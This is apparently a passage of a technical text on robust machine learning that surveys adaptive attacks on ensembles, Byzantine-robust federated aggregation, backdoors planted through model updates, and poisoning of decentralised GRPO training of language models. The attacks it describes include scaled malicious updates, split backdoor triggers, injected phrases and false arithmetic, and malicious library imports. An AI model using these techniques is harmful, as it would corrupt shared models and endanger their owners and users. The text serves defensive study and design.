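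According to *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), methods that train for diversity aim to make an adversarial example transfer to only a few members of an ensemble. *Learning from Peers* (2025) summarises several of these methods. TRS pushes the members' gradients towards being orthogonal and also smooths the members. GAL tries to shrink the set of alterations that work on several members. ADP makes the members differ in the probabilities they give to wrong answers, and DVERGE extracts the fragile features that each member relies on.

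This approach is vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows about the ensemble can search for one input that defeats all of it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) built such attacks against three combined defences for image classifiers. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the models, and measured the average distortion needed, meaning how much an image had to change.

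One defence consisted of 21 digit classifiers: a generalist and 20 specialists, each trained on some of the digits. Disagreement among them was supposed to reveal an attack. Warren He and colleagues added up the errors of all the relevant classifiers and searched for an image that made them agree on a wrong digit chosen in advance. They succeeded on every image they tried, and needed only 81% more distortion than for a single classifier.

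Another defence, feature squeezing, compared a classifier's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. On images of digits, evading the combined defence took 23% more distortion than evading colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, evading the combined defence took less distortion, which suggests that the attack on colour reduction alone had not found the smallest possible changes.

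He and colleagues also combined three attack detectors that other teams had designed separately, rejecting an image if any one of them flagged it. To attack all three, they treated the classifier and detectors as one model with an extra class, "adversarial", and searched for images that this model misclassified without labelling them "adversarial". The distortion needed rose only from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which is still too small to see. This was partly because attacks transferred between detectors. Those built on one detector alone fooled each of the others between 18% and 96% of the time. As in the prompt-injection competition, transfer was uneven. One detector missed over 90% of the attacks built on the other two, but attacks built on it fooled them only about 20% of the time.

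By 2020, adaptive attacks had broken so many published defences that researchers were writing guidance on how to design such attacks. An ensemble's resistance to attacks built on single models is therefore weak evidence that it can resist an attacker who targets the whole ensemble.

### Hardening with attacks from several models

Hardening means making each model harder to fool, usually through adversarial training. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* calls this the de facto standard defence. Its main drawbacks are the extra computation and the risk that the model learns to resist only the kinds of attack it has seen.

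Ensemble adversarial training tries to reduce that risk by training a model on adversarial examples generated from other models as well as from itself. The name is confusing because the result can be a single hardened model. Some researchers also use the term for training on several attack methods, either by averaging over them or using the most damaging one for each example.

*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested these ideas on 12 detectors for malware, network intrusion and spam, using 15 attacks and eight defences. Against adaptive attackers, neither combining models nor existing forms of ensemble adversarial training reliably improved robustness. The paper's own version of this training, which searches for the most robust way to weight the attacks, resisted multiple attack methods and adaptive attacks. Because the same team designed the defence and the attacks, this is weaker evidence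 than if outsiders had tried and failed to break it.

More recent results support training on varied examples. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained detectors of faked media on examples from several attacks and several surrogate models. This improved robustness to transferred attacks and to attacks not used in training, but the benefit shrank when the dataset changed. A company that hardens a model on last year's invoices should therefore test it again on invoices from new suppliers.

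*Learning from Peers* proposes collaborative adversarial training for the members of an ensemble. *E-SMAD* (2026) builds an ensemble from student models and argues that researchers have underexplored structured diversity among students. This approach is in tension with the digits experiment by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, which found that a common teacher made a pool easier to break with few attacks. A buyer of such an ensemble should ask for results from an attack on all its members together.

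### Choosing a model at random

An ensemble's owner can also draw one member at random for each input, so the attacker cannot know which model to fool. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) stresses that the draw must be independent of the input, because the attacker could otherwise influence it.

How much the draw helps depends on a detail that is easy to miss. Suppose an owner has two classifiers, an attacker can fool each of them on 40 of 100 inputs, and the owner picks between them with equal probability:

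| Where the weaknesses lie | Expected errors per 100 inputs |
|---|---|
| Same 40 inputs, and one alteration fools both models | 40 |
| Same 40 inputs, but each model needs a different alteration | 20 |
| Different inputs for each model | 40 |

In the last case, the attacker can now succeed on 80 inputs, but only half the time on each, so the owner gains nothing. Choosing a model at random helps only on inputs where both models are vulnerable, but to different alterations.

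*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that an ensemble that picks one member at random for each prediction is never less robust than its least robust member. It therefore matches or improves on its members when they are all about equally robust, but it can be worse than the best one. For example, if an attacker could fool one classifier on 10 inputs and another on 40 different ones, picking between them with equal probability would give 25 expected errors, compared with 10 from using the better classifier alone.

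Repeated attempts weaken the defence further. If an altered message fools one of two filters, it has a 75% chance of getting through at least once when sent twice, and a 97% chance when sent five times.

Measuring the robustness of a random draw is also difficult. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* calls an attack method consistent if it finds a harmful alteration whenever one exists and every member classifies the original input correctly. Inconsistent methods miss some of these alterations, which makes the ensemble look safer than it is. A proof would avoid this problem, but *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) shows that proving robustness against every possible attack is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

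The same reasoning can apply to the data a model uses. *Defending via strategic ML selection* (Farchi, Shehory and Barash, 2019) describes a game in which a learner picks one attribute from each group of interchangeable attributes, and an attacker tampers with one in each group. The game has an equilibrium in which both sides pick uniformly at random. With two pairs of attributes, the learner then uses one tampered attribute on average. The defence is therefore only partial, and it depends on the attributes really being interchangeable.

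Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020), in *Playing to Learn Better*, replaced the fixed draw with a repeated game. Their system plays against a simulated attacker to estimate how often attacks of each strength occur, then selects among three text classifiers according to expected accuracy and cost. One classifier had no hardening, and the other two had trained on restaurant and shop reviews with one or two rounds of character replacement. With one of the two selection rules, the accuracies were:

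| Rounds of character replacement in the test | Unhardened classifier | Most hardened classifier | Selection by the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 68.1% | 75.0% | 72.2% |

The game's strategy saved money by using cheaper classifiers for some inputs, but always using the most hardened classifier was more accurate in every row of the table. All three classifiers had the same architecture, so they should cost about the same to run. The saving therefore matters only if the company counts the cost of hardening a model each time it uses it. A repeated game would make more sense if the robust option were a much larger model or a human reviewer.

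### Limiting errors that several models share

Even without an attacker, several models may all fail on the same person or document. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether one dataset can produce k accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. Let q be the probability that a model gets a given input wrong, taken over the randomness in both the data and the training. If each of the k models is trained on its own independent dataset, they are all wrong with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.1 and five models, that is 1 in 100,000.

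With a shared dataset, the result depends on where the errors come from. Sometimes the data lack something essential. Suppose a rare type of legitimate customer makes up a share p of the population, and the dataset has about 1/p people. The chance that it contains no such customer is roughly 37%, and all k models may then reject these customers, however large k is. With t times as much data, the chance falls to about e⁻ᵗ, so reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and 0.1% takes 6.9 times. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to get the probability of joint failure down to γ.

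In other cases, the error comes from the training algorithm's random choices, which are set by a number called a seed. Retraining with new seeds then helps. The proof uses a property called pointwise replicability, which an algorithm has at level ρ if, with the seed held fixed, two independent datasets lead to the same prediction on any given input with probability at least 1 − ρ. The seed then largely determines whether the model is right. Most seeds give the right answer when q is small, so each new seed provides a nearly independent chance of a correct prediction.

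For inputs with q below 1/2, with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset, the probability that all k models fail together is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, this bound is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, for at least 90% of datasets. That is well below the 10% failure probability of a single model, but far above the 0.001% that independent datasets would give.

Replicability also needs a lot of data, and the amount grows at roughly 1/ρ² or faster. Cohen and colleagues recommend giving each model its own part of a larger dataset, unless a company needs replicability for another reason. Even with a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves may have a lower guaranteed rate of joint failure than two copies of a model trained on everything, though each may be less accurate alone.

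These guarantees apply to an input fixed before training. They do not cover adversarial examples, because an attacker can examine the finished models and look for an input that defeats them all. Training the models on separate data can remove one cause of shared weaknesses, but the only way to find out how many remain is to attack the finished group.

### Which defence to use

Hardening is the best default because it still helps when the attacker knows about it, and a firm can do it without controlling anyone else's models. For Larkfield's fraud model, the group could train on payment descriptions altered to fool several models, assume a somewhat stronger attacker than it expects, and check how many ordinary payments the hardened model misclassifies.

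Diversity is most useful against outsiders, who must build an attack on other models and rely on it transferring. A forger who has never seen the five invoice readers may fool one or two but be outvoted by the others. Diversity offers less protection against an insider with copies of all five, who can optimise one invoice against the whole group. The owner should therefore also harden each reader, train them on separate data where there is enough, and measure how many attempts an attacker needs to defeat the group when targeting all five together.

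Choosing a model at random is suitable when the models are about equally robust, have different weaknesses on the same inputs, and face an attacker who loses a lot from a failed attempt. It could deter a forger who loses a supplier account after one rejected invoice, but it would do little against a spammer who can resend the same message without penalty. If one model is clearly more robust than the others, the owner should use that model every time.

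## Combining model updates from parties that may be malicious

Hardening protects a finished model from altered inputs. Larkfield's fraud model can also be attacked during training, because eleven banks send changes to it and nobody outside a bank can inspect the data behind its changes. The group needs a way to combine twelve sets of changes that still works if one or two members are malicious.

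### How federated learning works

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe a standard round of training:

1. The server sends the current model, θ, to all participants or to a random sample of them.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each participant subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with, and sends back the difference, gᵢ. This is its update.
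4. The server averages the n updates and adds the result to the model: θ_new = θ + (1/n) Σgᵢ.

The rounds continue until the model stops improving. An update contains one number for each of the model's parameters, so it can be millions of numbers long. The examples below follow just one of these numbers.

Federated learning systems are either cross-device or cross-silo. Cross-device systems can have millions of phones, with a small fraction taking part in each round. Cross-silo systems have tens or hundreds of organisations, and usually all of them take part in every round. Larkfield's group of twelve is a small cross-silo system.

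A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, including values chosen to do the most harm. Suppose four honest members send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fifth sends −20. The average is −3.2, so the model moves quickly in the wrong direction. The attacker can choose what the average will be. To get −3.2, it multiplies that target by five and subtracts the honest total of 4.0, which gives −20.

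Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same attack works against every weighted average in which the attacker has some weight. They assumed that the attacker knows what everyone else sent. A real attacker would usually have to guess this, but a rough guess is enough to ruin the model.

### Rules that resist a few attackers

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of any small group of participants. Two common rules treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, which is 1.0 in the example. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of attackers the group wants to withstand. With f = 1, it drops −20 and 1.1 and returns 0.97. Both rules can work when fewer than half of the participants are attackers, although the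 trimmed mean does so only if f is large enough.

Krum compares whole updates instead. It looks for one that has many others close to it:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. This is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and ignore the rest.

In the example, Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −20 scores about 878, so Krum returns 1.0.

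Two attackers can defeat the seemingly simpler rule of choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose a sixth member joins the five above and sends −3.2. The average of all six updates is now exactly −3.2. Because the average of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them, the rule must select the sixth member's update. The first attacker has shifted the average, and the second has sent an update equal to it. Krum avoids this because distant updates do not count towards an honest update's score.

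Krum uses only one participant's update per round, so the other participants' work is wasted. MultiKrum calculates the same scores but averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it averages the four honest updates in the first example and returns 1.0.

The original proof for Krum requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers, so a group of twelve can withstand up to four attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) changes the rule slightly so that it can withstand any number of attackers below half the group. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) makes a similar change to MultiKrum.

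### What a rule can guarantee

The number of attackers that a rule "tolerates" says only that the error is limited. It does not say how large the error can be. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this with a robustness coefficient, κ*. It is the largest value that the following ratio can take for any set of updates:

(distance from the combined update to the honest average)² / (variance of the honest updates)

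If κ* is 1, a rule's result can miss the honest average by up to one standard deviation of the honest updates. Earlier papers proved that a rule's error stayed below some multiple of the variance, but different proofs could give the same rule different multiples. κ* is the smallest multiple that always holds, so each rule has only one. The paper calls κ* optimal because no smaller multiple would always hold. It does not prove that MultiKrum, the rule it mainly studies, is optimal.

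Nobody has calculated κ* exactly for these rules, but there are limits on it. For twelve participants, the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues, together with earlier ones collected by Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, give:

| Rule | Most attackers it can withstand among 12 | κ* with two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | Unlimited |
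| Median | 5 | At most 6.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 5 | At most 1.9 |
| Krum | 4 (adapted version: 5) | 1.0 to 7.3 |
| MultiKrum, averaging ten updates | 4 (adapted version: 5) | 1.0 to 3.7 |

MultiKrum's upper limit is never higher than Krum's, which is consistent with most practitioners preferring MultiKrum. Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but the 2022 paper had already proved this for its modified version under an older measure. The trimmed mean has the best guarantee in the table, but it is not necessarily the best rule against every attack, because the guarantees cover worst cases and the true values may be well below the limits.

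No rule can have a κ* below f/(n − 2f). For twelve participants, this lower bound is 0.1 with one attacker, 0.25 with two, 1 with four and 2.5 with five. A rule that withstands five attackers out of twelve may therefore still produce a very poor update.

The floor exists because honest participants have different data. Suppose four honest banks send updates of 0, 0, 0 and 3, perhaps because only the fourth has seen a new kind of fraud. The honest average is 0.75. If an attacker adds another 0, the median of the five updates is 0, so the model learns nothing from the fourth bank.

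No aggregation rule can guarantee a ratio of squared error to honest variance below 1/3 when one of five banks is an attacker. In this example, the server receives the same numbers, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3, whether the attacker sent a 0 or the 3. If the attacker sent the 3, the four honest banks agree on 0 and their variance is zero, so any rule with a finite κ* must return 0. The rule must then also return 0 if the attacker sent a 0, because the numbers are the same. In that case the squared error is 0.5625 and the honest variance is 1.6875, so the ratio is exactly 1/3.

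More training rounds do not remove this error. Chen and colleagues proved that for any robust rule there are training problems on which the model either never moves or never settles at the honest optimum. The remaining error grows with the differences between participants' data. The attackers in their proof train normally and send genuine updates, and they do harm only because the rule must allow for the possibility that unusual participants are malicious.

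*Fixing by Mixing* reduces the effect of these differences by replacing each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before applying a rule such as Krum. With 100 participants and one attacker, this lowers the proven limit for Krum from 6.1 to about 0.6. But with 12 participants and two attackers, it raises the limit from 7.5 to 13.6, so the proof is no reason for Larkfield's group to use it.

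### Attacks that ruin accuracy

The crudest attackers send random noise, enormous values or their honest update with the sign reversed. Such updates ruin an average, but a robust aggregation rule can easily exclude them because they lie far from the other updates.

More careful attackers stay within the spread of the honest values. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is then −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. Two values of −0.15 would have produced the same median and been less conspicuous.

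Krum can fail in a similar way. Suppose all the attackers send the same small update pointing against the honest average. When attackers are almost half of the group, most of a malicious update's neighbours are exact copies of it, at a distance of zero. Random differences between batches of data separate an honest update from its neighbours, so the malicious update can get the lowest score.

This is consistent with the original proof for Krum, which applies only when the honest updates vary little compared with the size of the true gradient. That condition becomes harder to meet late in training, when the gradient shrinks but the random variation remains.

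Later attacks tune the size of the shift. In Min-Max, which Xiao and colleagues summarise, attackers shift their update as far as they can without making it the one farthest from any other. Min-Sum sets a stricter limit on the total distance. Both attacks normally require attackers to share what they know about honest updates and agree on what to send.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, showed that attackers do not need this coordination. Each compromised participant trains honestly, then shifts its update in the opposite direction. It estimates how large a shift will go unnoticed from how much the shared model has changed between rounds, which every participant can see. It does not need to know the server's rule or contact other attackers.

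With 20% of participants malicious, the attack lowered accuracy on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs as follows:

| Rule | Digits: accuracy without attack | Points lost | Photographs: accuracy without attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.0% | 81.4 | 86.5% | 76.5 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 84.3% | 67.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 80.4% | 51.2 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 82.4% | 26.1 |
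| MultiKrum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 81.6% | 21.9 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 80.2% | 8.8 |

FLAME is a newer defence that groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise, but it did barely better than the average. The same was true of several other recent defences, while the older median and MultiKrum did much better. FLTrust did best because its server trains on a small set of trusted data and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own.

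XFED was not always the most damaging attack. On the photographs, the median lost 35 and 38 points under two rival attacks, compared with 26 under XFED. XFED matters because it removes a practical obstacle for attackers, the need for compromised participants to communicate. Defenders therefore cannot count on detecting traffic between them.

### Backdoors planted through updates

An attacker may prefer to keep the model working and plant a backdoor in it. A dishonest bank could take records of fraudulent payments, give them an unusual combination of amount and merchant code, label them "legitimate" and train on them alongside its real data. The resulting update trains the shared model to classify any payment with that combination as legitimate. Tests on ordinary payments would show almost no change.

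Averaging dilutes such an update, so the attacker may enlarge it. In a group of twelve, multiplying an update by twelve cancels the division by twelve. If the honest updates are small, as they are near the end of training, a single scaled update can replace the shared model with the attacker's own version. The server can prevent this by capping the size of each update, but the attacker can then send smaller ones over many rounds. (Merging finished models can bring in backdoors too.)

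In a distributed backdoor, several attackers each train on one piece of the trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, noticed that the standard comparison was of four attackers who each had one piece to one attacker who had the whole trigger. Researchers long believed that splitting the trigger made the backdoor stronger and harder to detect, but none of 19 studies of such attacks had compared a split trigger with a whole one delivered by the same attackers.

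Lian and colleagues made that comparison in 875 training runs on image classifiers. In the main experiment, the server picked ten of 100 participants at random each round, and the attackers controlled four of the 100. The trigger was four short bars in a corner of the image. The attack succeeded when the model gave the attacker's chosen label to an image with the full trigger.

Adding attackers raised the attack's success rate in every comparison, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions had the same chance to tune their training. In a test with enlarged updates, the success rate of one attacker that attacked four times was within 6.1 points of that of four attackers that attacked once each.

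Splitting the trigger helped the attack when the pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10 photographs, after 100 further rounds with only honest participants, the split trigger was 16.6 points more successful than the whole one when there was one bar in each corner of the image, but 9.6 points less successful when the bars were close together.

Splitting the trigger also changed what the model learned. A model trained on pieces responded to the most effective single piece about 86% as often as to the full trigger, compared with 19% for a model trained on the whole trigger. An inspector who tests only the full trigger could therefore miss pieces that work alone. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that had used distributed backdoors to test attacks or defences, and none had tested the pieces individually.

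The team also tried four defences on CIFAR-10, with the bars close together:

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success, whole trigger | Success, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit plus noise | 86.6% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| FLAME | 81.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 86.5% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| MultiKrum | 84.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

MultiKrum was the most effective defence, letting through only about 5% of the malicious updates. FLAME, which had failed against XFED, gave some protection here. A defence that works against one kind of attack may therefore fail against another, so the group has to test for both lost accuracy and backdoors.

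Repairing the model afterwards was difficult. Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. When the bars were in the four corners, the split backdoor still succeeded 58.4% of the time after this repair, compared with 35.4% for the whole one.

All these filters need access to individual updates. Some groups use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, so that the server cannot learn about any member's data from its update. The server then cannot calculate a median or Krum's distances in the usual way. A group that wants both this privacy and protection from malicious updates has to account for the conflict before it chooses a rule.

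### How many attackers to plan for

The trimmed mean, Krum and MultiKrum all need an estimate of f. Chen and colleagues measured what happens when it is wrong. They divided CIFAR-10 among 16 participants, used the trimmed mean, and compared runs without attackers to runs in which four participants sent random noise. The table shows the accuracy of the final model:

| Attackers the rule allows for | None present, similar data | None present, very different data | Four present, similar data | Four present, very different data |
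|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

When participants had similar data, allowing for one attacker too few cut accuracy from 75.8% to 25.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Allowing for too many attackers lowered accuracy only slightly. When participants' data differed greatly, protecting against four attackers lowered accuracy by 17 points even though nobody attacked, because the rule kept discarding honest but unusual values. The attackers sent random noise, which is easy to exclude, so a subtler attack could do more damage even when the number of attackers is estimated correctly.

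The number of active attackers can also change during training. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers that behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust and attack in others. A filter that always sorts updates into two groups and discards the smaller one throws away honest updates in rounds without attacks, and keeps the malicious updates if attackers form the larger group. *EnCAgg* instead uses a few participants known to be honest as reference points and lets the number of groups vary.

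Researchers disagree about how many malicious participants a real system is likely to face. According to Mouri and colleagues, successful attacks on accuracy have typically required about 20% of participants. In a network of a million phones, that means compromising 200,000 devices and, for most attacks, coordinating them. Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that this was impractical and concluded that plain averaging was enough to protect real systems.

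Mouri and colleagues reject that conclusion. They argue that ordinary malware could infect many phones and let each one attack alone. In their digits experiment, 5% of participants were enough to break five recent defences, including FLAME. In a system of a million phones, that would still be 50,000 phones, so the result only partly answers the objection.

Backdoors need fewer attackers. In experiments by Lian and colleagues, attackers controlled 4% of participants, and on average fewer than one took part in each round. The backdoor still worked 71.5% of the time against a defence that limited the size of updates and added noise. Published experiments therefore do not justify treating 20% as a safe threshold, although they provide little evidence about shares as small as one in 10,000.

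The dispute matters less for a small group like Larkfield's, because one corrupt bank is already 8% of the group and two are 17%. Mouri and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to breach several well-defended organisations, which is a good reason to plan for one or two attackers instead of five. But one breach may compromise all the banks that use the same software supplier for training, so the group should count those banks as a single possible attacker that controls several updates.

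### Using trusted data, or no server

A server with trusted data can check updates against that data as well as against each other, so it can detect an attack even when the malicious updates agree with each other. Xiao and colleagues use such data to calculate a trusted direction, and turn each update towards it by an amount that depends on how far the two diverge. This keeps some of the information in unusual honest updates, which Krum would discard.

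The trusted data must represent all clients. When Mouri and colleagues made FLTrust's trusted data less balanced, its accuracy on a set of shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. They also object that collecting clients' data on the server defeats the purpose of federated learning. Larkfield's group could avoid that problem by using old cases that members have agreed to share.

A small trusted dataset can also help to check for unfairness. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who falsify attributes such as sex in their own training data, so that the model treats groups unequally, and who also add noise to reduce accuracy. The defence enlarges the trusted dataset with synthetic records and uses it to check each update for unfairness and reduced accuracy.

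Every guarantee so far assumes that the server is honest. Blanchard and colleagues suggest running several copies of the server so that no single machine can corrupt the result. Participants can also do without a server by exchanging models with their neighbours in a network and combining what they receive. Each participant then needs its own robust rule for combining models, and the protection it gives depends on the share of attackers among that participant's neighbours.

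If two of Larkfield's twelve members are corrupt, a bank that exchanges models with only four others might be connected to both. Two of the five models it combines (including its own), or 40%, would then be malicious, even though only 17% of the group's members are corrupt. Lian and colleagues cite work on peer-to-peer training in which the attackers' positions in the network affected how well their backdoors worked. A small group should therefore connect every member to every other, or keep the server.

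### Choosing a rule and noticing that it is failing

A group can choose its rule in five steps:

1. Decide how many updates one attacker could control. Count members with common owners, administrators or training software together.
2. Calculate f/(n − 2f). If it is near 1 or above, no rule will give much protection, and the group needs trusted data, more independent members or stricter admission.
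3. Train with each candidate rule on past data without attackers. Record the accuracy for every member separately, because a good average can hide the loss of one member's knowledge.
4. Attack each candidate with noise, small coordinated shifts, uncoordinated shifts, enlarged updates and backdoors. Use the expected number of attackers and then one more.
5. Choose the rule with the best result under the worst attack, among those whose cost without an attack every member can accept.

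MultiKrum and the trimmed mean are reasonable first candidates for Larkfield's group, each configured to tolerate two attackers and combined with a limit on the size of each update. If members can agree on a balanced set of old cases, the group should also test FLTrust. A plain average is justified only if the members trust each other's security as much as their own.

Once the system is running, the clearest warning is a fall in accuracy on test data that no participant controls. The server should also record which updates the rule excludes. A bank excluded in most rounds may be malicious, or it may be the only one seeing a new kind of fraud, so somebody has to examine its cases before removing it. If accuracy falls for that bank while improving for the others, this suggests a new kind of fraud.

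Updates that are much more similar than expected from the members' data may come from coordinated attackers. Attackers like those in *XFED* send different updates, so a lack of unusually similar updates is only weak evidence that no members are malicious.

A backdoor may cause none of these signs. The group has only twelve members, so it can look for a backdoor by retraining the model without each member in turn and comparing the decisions. If a type of payment passes only when one bank takes part, investigators should check that bank's labels first. Two banks that plant the same backdoor could evade this test, so the group should also leave out each pair of members if it has the computing capacity for 66 extra training runs.

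## Sharing generated answers during reinforcement learning

The banks in Larkfield's group exchange updates, but some groups of language models exchange written answers. Answers are easier for people to read than updates, but an attacker can hide poison in an otherwise correct answer, and there is no obvious way to take the median of several texts.

### How models train on each other's answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for language models, compares several answers to the same question. Writing those answers takes most of the computation. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on computers that anyone could contribute, and writing answers took about 4.5 times as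 much computation as updating the model. Text is also quick to send, so distant computers can share the work of writing answers.

In decentralised GRPO, each participant, or node, has its own model. One round works like this:

1. Each node takes questions that an automatic checker can mark, such as maths problems with known answers.
2. Its model writes several answers to each question.
3. The nodes send their answers to each other.
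4. Each node scores all the answers, typically giving 1 for a correct final answer in the right format and 0 for anything else.
5. Each node updates its model as if that model had written every answer itself.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, published what they describe as the first attacks on this kind of training. They distinguish two forms. In the vertical form, each node chooses its own questions and writes every answer to them. In the horizontal form, all nodes answer the same questions and each writes a share of the answers. With four nodes and 12 answers per question, a malicious node would control all 12 answers to a quarter of the questions in the vertical form, and three answers to every question in the horizontal form.

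Training on other nodes' answers can help a lot. In *Sharing is Caring* (2025), Amico, Andrade and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained eight small models. The models' total reward was 94% higher when half of their training answers came from other nodes than when each model trained alone. In early experiments the team also rewarded correct formatting, but it removed that reward because the right format spread almost immediately without it. A harmful behaviour can spread in the same way if it appears in correct answers.

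### One score for the whole answer

GRPO turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The checker scores only the final answer and the format, but the score applies to the whole text. When the advantage is positive, training therefore reinforces a harmful sentence in the reasoning as much as the correct working around it.

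Suppose a malicious node contributes three of the 12 answers, all poisoned but correct, and three of the nine honest answers are also correct. Six answers score 1 and six score 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets −1. Half of the answers that the update makes more likely are poisoned, and none of those it makes less likely are.

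The effect depends on how good the honest models are:

| Correct honest answers (of nine) | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each poisoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.28 | +0.30 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

If all 12 answers are correct, none scores higher than the others and the model learns nothing from the group. The attack is therefore strongest early in training, when correct answers are rare. Once an honest model has learned the poisoned behaviour, its own correct answers also spread it to the other nodes.

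In the vertical form, the attacker doesn't need honest models to make mistakes. Twelve correct poisoned answers would have no effect, so the attacker can instead send six of them with six pieces of gibberish. If a share p of the group is poisoned and correct and the rest scores 0, the combined effect of the poisoned answers is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This is largest when p is one half, and is still 80% of the maximum when p is one fifth.

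### What the attacks achieved

Blagoev and colleagues used four models of 1.5 billion parameters, one of them malicious, and ran each experiment five times. They tried four attacks:

- **Inserted text.** The attacker added the phrase "All hail to the thief" to the reasoning in correct maths answers. Nearly 100% of the honest models' answers contained it within about 40 updates.
- **False arithmetic.** The attacker wrote that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5, but kept the final answer correct. About 90% of relevant answers from honest models eventually contained the error. These models did much worse on questions that needed the sum, because they carried the mistake through to the final answer.
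- **Malicious code.** The attacker's programs imported a library that the attacker could control. Honest models copied this in over 50% of their programs. The library could be harmless during training and turn malicious after the model is in use.
- **Overlong answers.** The attacker had the trained model write 80 answers to each question, and sent the longest of those with the highest reward. Honest models' answers more than doubled in length, which would make the models more expensive to run.

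The false arithmetic attack worked only in the vertical form, because the attacker had to choose questions that involved the targeted sum. The attack still worked when the attacker controlled a much smaller share of the answers. Horizontal text insertion failed at very low shares.

The attacks also worked on models of 3 billion parameters, although most took longer. Hiding the correct answers from the nodes did not stop the attacks. The attacker generated several solutions, took the most common final answer as correct, and poisoned a solution that reached it. In tests of text insertion and overlong answers, this worked as well as knowing the correct answers.

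A falling reward is an unreliable warning sign. Honest models' rewards fell clearly during the code attack but only slightly during text insertion.

Poisoned questions are a separate risk. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted a backdoor by adding a small amount of poisoned training data, so that training rewarded harmful responses and penalised refusals when a trigger was present. This matters for shared training because nodes in Amico and colleagues' system send the question, the correct answer and the checking instructions with their own answers. A receiving node would be safer if it looked up the correct answer and the checking rule in its own copy of the dataset.

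### Checking token probabilities or asking a judge

Blagoev and colleagues proposed two defences. The first checks whether the shared model could plausibly have generated the answer. The receiving node runs the text through its own model and rejects the answer if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point. This takes little compute, but it requires all nodes to have the same model. If the models differ, an honest node's answer can contain tokens that the receiving node's model rates as improbable.

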